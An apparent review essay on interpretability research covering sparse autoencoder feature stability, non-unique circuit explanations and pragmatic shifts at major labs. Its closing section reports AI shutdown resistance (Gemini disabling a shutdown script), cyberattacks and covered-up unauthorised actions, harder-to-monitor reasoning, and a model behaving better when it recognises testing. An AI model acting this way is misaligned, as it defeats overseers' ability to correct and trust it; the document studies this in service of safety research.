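Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried changing the training objective instead. They added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights:

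loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖Wₑ‖² + ‖W_d‖²)

If many dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, a preference for small weights may lead different runs to the same one. With this preference, the fraction of strictly shared features rose from under 2% to about 35% for TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds.

Those percentages cover only "alive" features, though, and the penalty left about 90% of the dictionary dead. At one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 features stayed alive. If 35% of those recur, that is about 600 features, while 2% of the original dictionary would be about 330. The number of repeatable features therefore grew much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

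The surviving features seemed more useful for steering what the model writes. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But 115 of the 300 sampled features from the penalised SAE had no valid description, and the researchers left them out. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate with the penalty to 8.0%.

### When the dictionary grows

Two runs can agree closely and still describe only one of several possible sets of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. SAEs of the same size matched on 94% of their features, much more than Paulo and Belrose found. Agreement was more likely because the SAEs used an L1 penalty and a match required only similar decoder directions.

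The features changed much more between dictionary sizes. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Leask and colleagues inserted the larger SAE's features into the smaller SAE one at a time. Features without a close match usually reduced the reconstruction error, so they contained information that the smaller SAE had missed. One of these responded to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Features with a close match usually increased the error, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice.

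A larger dictionary can merge old features as well as split them and add new ones. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six features needs both "blue" and "square" to represent a blue square, but a dictionary of nine can have a single feature for each combination. Training favours the nine-feature dictionary, even though "blue square" adds no information beyond "blue" and "square".

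To look for merged features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The meta-SAE's features resembled those of ordinary SAEs of about the same size, but they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so merging can't explain everything in the larger dictionary.

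Building a category tree by linking small dictionaries to large ones is difficult because "Einstein" would need to sit under "scientist", "German" and "famous person" at once, and a tree allows only one parent. Whether "Einstein" appears as one feature or several also depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

Larger dictionaries may not always be less repeatable. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as dictionaries grew. But when Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The studies differ in where they read the activations and how they count matches, and the effect of dictionary size also seems to depend on the layer.

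### Plausible features in an untrained network

A feature could also be repeatable or easy to describe without reflecting anything the network learned. Researchers can check for this by training an SAE on a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues (2025), whose work Gerasimov and colleagues discuss, found that such SAEs can still produce features with plausible automatic descriptions.

An untrained transformer still receives a different vector for each token, and some of the difference between those vectors remains after the random layers. A feature from such a network could therefore be active only on "husky" and get a perfect label, even though the network has learned nothing about dogs.

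Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control with their own method. On an untrained GPT-2, automatic descriptions could again score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply across a wide range of cosine thresholds. In this comparison, repeatability, unlike description scores, distinguished the trained network from the untrained one, which is a strong reason to report both.

### Links between features

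A link from "animal" to "dog" can recur only if both features do. If features reappear independently, each in 75% of runs, both will reappear in 56% of runs, and a chain of three in 42%. At Llama's rate of 30%, a pair would reappear in 9% of runs. Real features probably aren't independent, and without that assumption, two features that each reappear in 75% of runs could appear together in anywhere from 50% to 75% of runs.

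Even then, the link between two features can disappear. In the earlier example of absorption, one run learns "animal" as (1, 0, 0) and "what makes it a dog" as (0, 1, 0). Another run might learn the same "animal" feature but represent dogs as (0.71, 0.71, 0). The two dog features have a cosine of 0.71, so they count as a match, and so do the two animal features. But the animal and dog features fire together on dogs only in the first run, so a researcher who links features by whether they fire together would miss the link in the second.

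Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often parent-child links between categories recur across seeds. Hierarchical and Tree SAEs would be the obvious ones to test first, because their links are explicit. Their broad features may recur, since Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a training method much like that of Matryoshka SAEs made features more consistent. But recurring features wouldn't show that each child keeps the same parent.

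*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests composition directly by comparing graphs of the effects between features across SAE seeds. Matching features one to one gave a score of only 0.22 for reconstructing one seed's graph from another's, where 1 is perfect. Writing each feature as a combination of several features from the other run raised the score to 0.57. This fits the idea that different runs divide up a similar space in different ways.

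Much of the remaining disagreement arose because the runs selected different features. The combinations recovered 0.85 of the graph on one run's selected features, but only 0.47 when the other run's graph was limited to that run's own selected features. Two runs can therefore contain similar connections but produce different diagrams.

The transcoders behind many attribution graphs have the same weakness. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that only about 22,000 of one transcoder's million features recurred with a second seed. In most of the settings tested, more than half of the recurring features were the original model's own neurons. That model had 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. This supports the case for tracing circuits through neurons.

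A close match in direction also doesn't guarantee that two features do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this on DINOv2, an image model, by removing a feature in one SAE and its match in another, then comparing the effects on the output. The share of pairs that passed this test rose between layer 6 and layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the number of pairs with a high cosine similarity.

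### Separately trained networks

All of these tests retrain the SAE but keep the network fixed. Results from retraining the network are harder to interpret, because the new network's feature directions might not match the original's if its coordinates are rotated, even if every feature has a counterpart. For the same reason, two models with a similar layout of layers need not have the same features.

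*Features of SAEs are universal*, by an independent researcher, tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. On the inner layers, an SAE trained on one copy usually reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than always guessing the average activation. After the second copy's activations were rotated to fit the first's as closely as possible, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations looked random, as expected if nothing in training favours particular coordinates.

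The good scores after rotation don't show that the two networks have the same features. In the same experiments, random noise with the right average and correlations scored 94% to 98%, so an SAE can reconstruct data that contain no features. The post also reports that, before any rotation, the best matches between the copies' SAE directions had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation in 512 dimensions, which should leave few close matches. The SAEs may have shared their starting weights and stayed close to them.

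According to Ghosh and colleagues, a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues found that sets of SAE features span similar spaces even in different language models. The individual features may still not correspond, as with two SAEs on the same network. A stronger test would be to find the rotation that aligns the two spaces on one set of texts, then check on new texts whether matched features are active on the same words and whether removing them has the same effect in both networks.

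## Whether a network has only one correct description

Two SAE runs can disagree because the tool is noisy, in which case more data or a better training objective may bring them closer. But they could also disagree because several descriptions fit the network equally well, and then even a perfect tool that checked every description would return more than one. A statistical model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

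### 45,543 accounts of one small network

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, the logical operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR takes more than one step, so an explanation should include the intermediate steps and the neurons that carry them out.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by running every set of connections that links the inputs to the output as a network on its own. They found 85 that always gave the right answer. A circuit with a redundant connection is counted separately from the same circuit without it, so some of the 85 probably differ very little.

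They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in each circuit. A neuron outputs a number, so this requires a cut-off above which the output counts as 1. An assignment passes if the value of every gate follows from the values of the gates that feed it. The circuits had an average of about 536 passing assignments, or 45,543 in total.

A made-up example shows how two assignments can both pass. Suppose the last two neurons before the output are h₁ and h₂, and the network outputs 1 when 3h₁ − 2h₂ is positive:

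| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | 3h₁ − 2h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Neuron h₁ computes OR. With a cut-off of 1.5, h₂ computes AND, and the output combines the two as "OR but not AND". With a cut-off of 0.5, h₂ detects that the inputs are equal, which is the opposite of XOR, so the output only has to reverse it. Both accounts fit all four rows, but they place the XOR computation at different layers.

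### Testing an algorithm by intervention

We can test these two accounts with an intervention that copies h₂ = 1 from the run on (0, 0) into the run on (0, 1). If h₂ stands for AND, the output should stay the same, because AND is 0 for both pairs of inputs. If h₂ stands for "equal", the output should change to 0. The score becomes 3 − 2 = 1, which is still positive, so the output stays at 1, as the AND account predicts.

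Causal abstraction turns this idea into a general standard. It requires a map between the network's activations and the variables of a simpler algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both always give the same answer when a researcher changes a variable in the algorithm and makes the matching change to the activations. In practice, researchers swap values between pairs of inputs and count how often the two answers agree.

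Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for XOR in this way, and both matched the trained network perfectly. Together, the algorithms fitted the network in 159 ways, using different neurons or activation ranges. Interventions can therefore rule out some accounts, as in the made-up example, but leave many others.

Larger networks had more valid explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for candidate algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. However, networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates, so a large network that performs many tasks may be less ambiguous than its size suggests.

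Searching a realistic network exhaustively isn't feasible, but Méloux and colleagues did search the last few layers of a larger network they had trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. These layers, with only three neurons each before the single output, contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. Any circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these. So the ambiguity also occurs in networks trained on images, although this search covered only the narrowest part of one.

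### When any map is allowed

The more flexible the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, the more algorithms count as correct descriptions of the network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, an unrestricted map lets any circuit for a task count as an implementation of any algorithm for that task.

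A nonsense algorithm for recognising huskies shows how this can happen. For each photograph, a coin toss sets p to 0 or 1. The value of q is the opposite of p if the network labels the photograph "husky", and the same as p otherwise. The algorithm answers "husky" when p and q differ, so it always agrees with the network.

In any layer where every photograph has a different activation, a lookup table can map each activation to its p and q. To change p from 0 to 1 and keep q, the researcher substitutes the activation of another photograph that has p = 1 and the same q. Later layers process this activation as usual and give the answer the algorithm predicts, so the match is perfect even though nothing in the network depends on the coin.

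Powerful probes have the same weakness. Testing on new photographs would expose the lookup table, which has no entries for them, but not a map powerful enough to compute the algorithm's variables by itself.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Real language models have too many possible circuits to list, but researchers can extract several and compare them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy from a sequence of random words. If the sequence contains "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C" again, the model should predict "D".

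The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, rare to common, or from a mixture of all four as a control. They extracted three circuits for each model and condition, using new words each time, for a total of 75.

Their algorithm replaces the signal along each connection between components, one at a time, with the signal from a scrambled prompt. If the model's prediction hardly changes, the algorithm permanently removes the connection. If two connections carry the same information, the algorithm can remove either one as long as the other remains, so a tiny difference in the data can determine which of them ends up in the circuit.

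These are some of the results. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number of distinct connections in the two together:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy of the strict core, as a share of the full circuit's | Benefit of band-specific connections to other bands, relative to their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% | 81% |
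| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% | 97% |

In the largest model, two circuits for the same word-frequency band had only slightly more connections in common than two circuits for different bands. Only 21% to 27% of the connections for a band appeared in all three of its circuits, yet each circuit did about as well on the other circuits' test data as on its own. Connections that appeared only in the rare-word circuits, for example, helped almost as much with common words as with rare ones.

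The strict core, which contains only the connections found in all five conditions, performs poorly by itself in the largest model. A looser core of connections found in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. So most of what the circuits need to perform well is common to most conditions, but the connections common to all five are not always enough.

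To check this without relying on circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied activations between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the prediction followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, and copying within a band worked hardly any better than copying between bands.

The circuits weren't completely interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. The researchers attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits keeping more connections. On a second task, making a verb agree with its subject, the difference went the other way in four of the five models, so the gap doesn't look like a general effect of word frequency.

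### How loose evaluation hides the differences

Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, so an attention head with only one connection in the circuit still sends its output everywhere it normally would. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the strict core this way, its accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. A researcher who used only this test would have thought the strict core was nearly sufficient.

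The result also depends on what replaces a removed signal. When the researchers used an average signal instead of one from a scrambled prompt, the 97% in the last row of the table fell to 66%, although the advantage for a connection's own band wasn't statistically significant.

Finding no functional difference between circuits is convincing only if the tests can detect one that exists. As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from memorised word pairs. In six trained models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. When applied to these models, the same tests found differences in both structure and function.

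So the tests could probably detect separate mechanisms in Pythia, but they could have missed differences smaller than those in the control. They also treated each connection as a whole, so they couldn't detect a single attention head using different features for rare and common words.

### Several hierarchies, or one at a coarser grain

On one reading of these results, the hierarchy in a network isn't unique. The XOR experiments support this, because two different algorithms passed the intervention test on the same network. Similarly, one description of an image classifier might have it finding "dog" first and then "husky", while another has it building "husky" directly from ears and facial markings. Both descriptions could pass every accepted test, in which case the tests would give no reason to prefer either.

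On the other reading, the hierarchy is unique when described more coarsely. The Pythia circuits contained different connections but shared a well-known two-step mechanism. Some heads attend to the previous word, and later heads use this to find the repeated passage and copy what came next. Between 85% and 100% of this mechanism was common to all conditions. A network can also contain several routes for the same information, and later layers may make up for a missing one. In that case, two circuits that each describe one route are both incomplete but don't contradict each other.

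The second reading fits the Pythia results better, though it is easy to make it true by choosing a vaguer description. For example, "This network turns photographs into labels" is a unique description, but it explains nothing. A coarse description is useful only if it still rules out some possible accounts of how the network works.

A researcher could look for such an account by collecting many circuits that pass the tests and keeping the statements that hold in all of them. In the made-up XOR example, "h₁ computes OR" holds in both accounts, but the layer that computes XOR differs. For the husky classifier, the researcher could check whether "dog" comes before "husky" in every passing circuit. If it does, the order doesn't depend on which circuit the researcher found.

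### Stricter rules for what counts as a match

Another response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. This excludes the coin-toss lookup table unless the set of photographs is small. But the restriction needs justification, because a network may store some things in a form that a linear map can't recover, and the restriction would then exclude the true account too.

Cammarata's proposal to study a network's own neurons would restrict the maps much further and remove the ambiguity that comes from choosing features. Some ambiguity would remain, since Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of interpretations per circuit even when they assigned each gate to a single neuron.

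Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. In their experiments, selecting for sparsity didn't narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that a single extra node is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states and include a reason for anything it leaves out, which current tests don't require.

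They also question whether it is reasonable to expect only one correct description. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions.

### Comparing whole classes of networks

Sun and Toneva avoid choosing between algorithms. They ask whether two models share one, without saying what it is. On their definition, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Comparing two individual circuits is then a mistake, because a single algorithm has many possible circuits. To compare models X and Y, they do the following:

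1. Make a variant of X by altering components outside its circuit for the task. This should leave the algorithm intact.
2. Check whether X's activations are at least as similar to the variant's as to Y's, judging similarity by how well a linear map converts one set into the other. If so, add a point.
3. Do the same for Y, with a variant of Y.
4. Repeat this n times and let s be the total number of points.

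congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If X and Y share an algorithm, Y should about half the time be as close to X as the variant is, so each round earns one point on average and the congruity is 1. If they use different algorithms, the variants should always be closer, so each round earns two points and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the measure on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the measure also detects partial similarity.

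They then studied GPT-2 and Pythia models choosing which of two names should complete a sentence. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.13 between the two families compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this holds up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a large one.

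But GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in design and training data, which could make their activations less similar even if they used the same algorithm. The method also needs a circuit for each pretrained model to determine which components can be altered safely, so any doubt about the circuit also applies to the method's results. When an algorithm is very abstract, two implementations can differ so much that similar activations are weak evidence of a shared algorithm. The upper bound that Sun and Toneva prove gets looser in this case.

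### Judging an account by its use

If several accounts pass the same tests, a researcher can also ask which is useful. Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved toward judging accounts by their usefulness, but for practical reasons that would apply even if every network had one correct description.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team no longer aims to reverse-engineer models completely. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress with proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. They were disappointed with the progress of more ambitious work, including their own, and found that most existing techniques work poorly on large models and long written reasoning. More capable models had also made new questions testable. They don't rule out that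 complete reverse-engineering could work with more time.

The team based its argument partly on its experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them, partly on improving how well they reconstruct activations, and learned little about whether the features were useful. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

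An explanation of a model's behaviour can be useful without mentioning layers or features. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read its written reasoning and concluded that it was treating two instructions as conflicting. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

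Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. According to Lindsey, the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has moved towards describing models at other levels of abstraction, and towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons include Claude Mythos 5.2's unwritten reasoning and OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have also directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators of such cases often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

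For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a description is the only correct one. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour in its tests, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Any other direction with the same effect would have been just as useful for this test.

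In an investigation, however, the choice between equally predictive descriptions can matter. Suppose an agent breaks into a computer system, and two accounts of its activations predict this equally well. According to one, the model believed it was being tested. According to the other, it recognised a rule and ignored it. These explanations call for different remedies, so the investigators need to find an intervention for which the two accounts predict different results.
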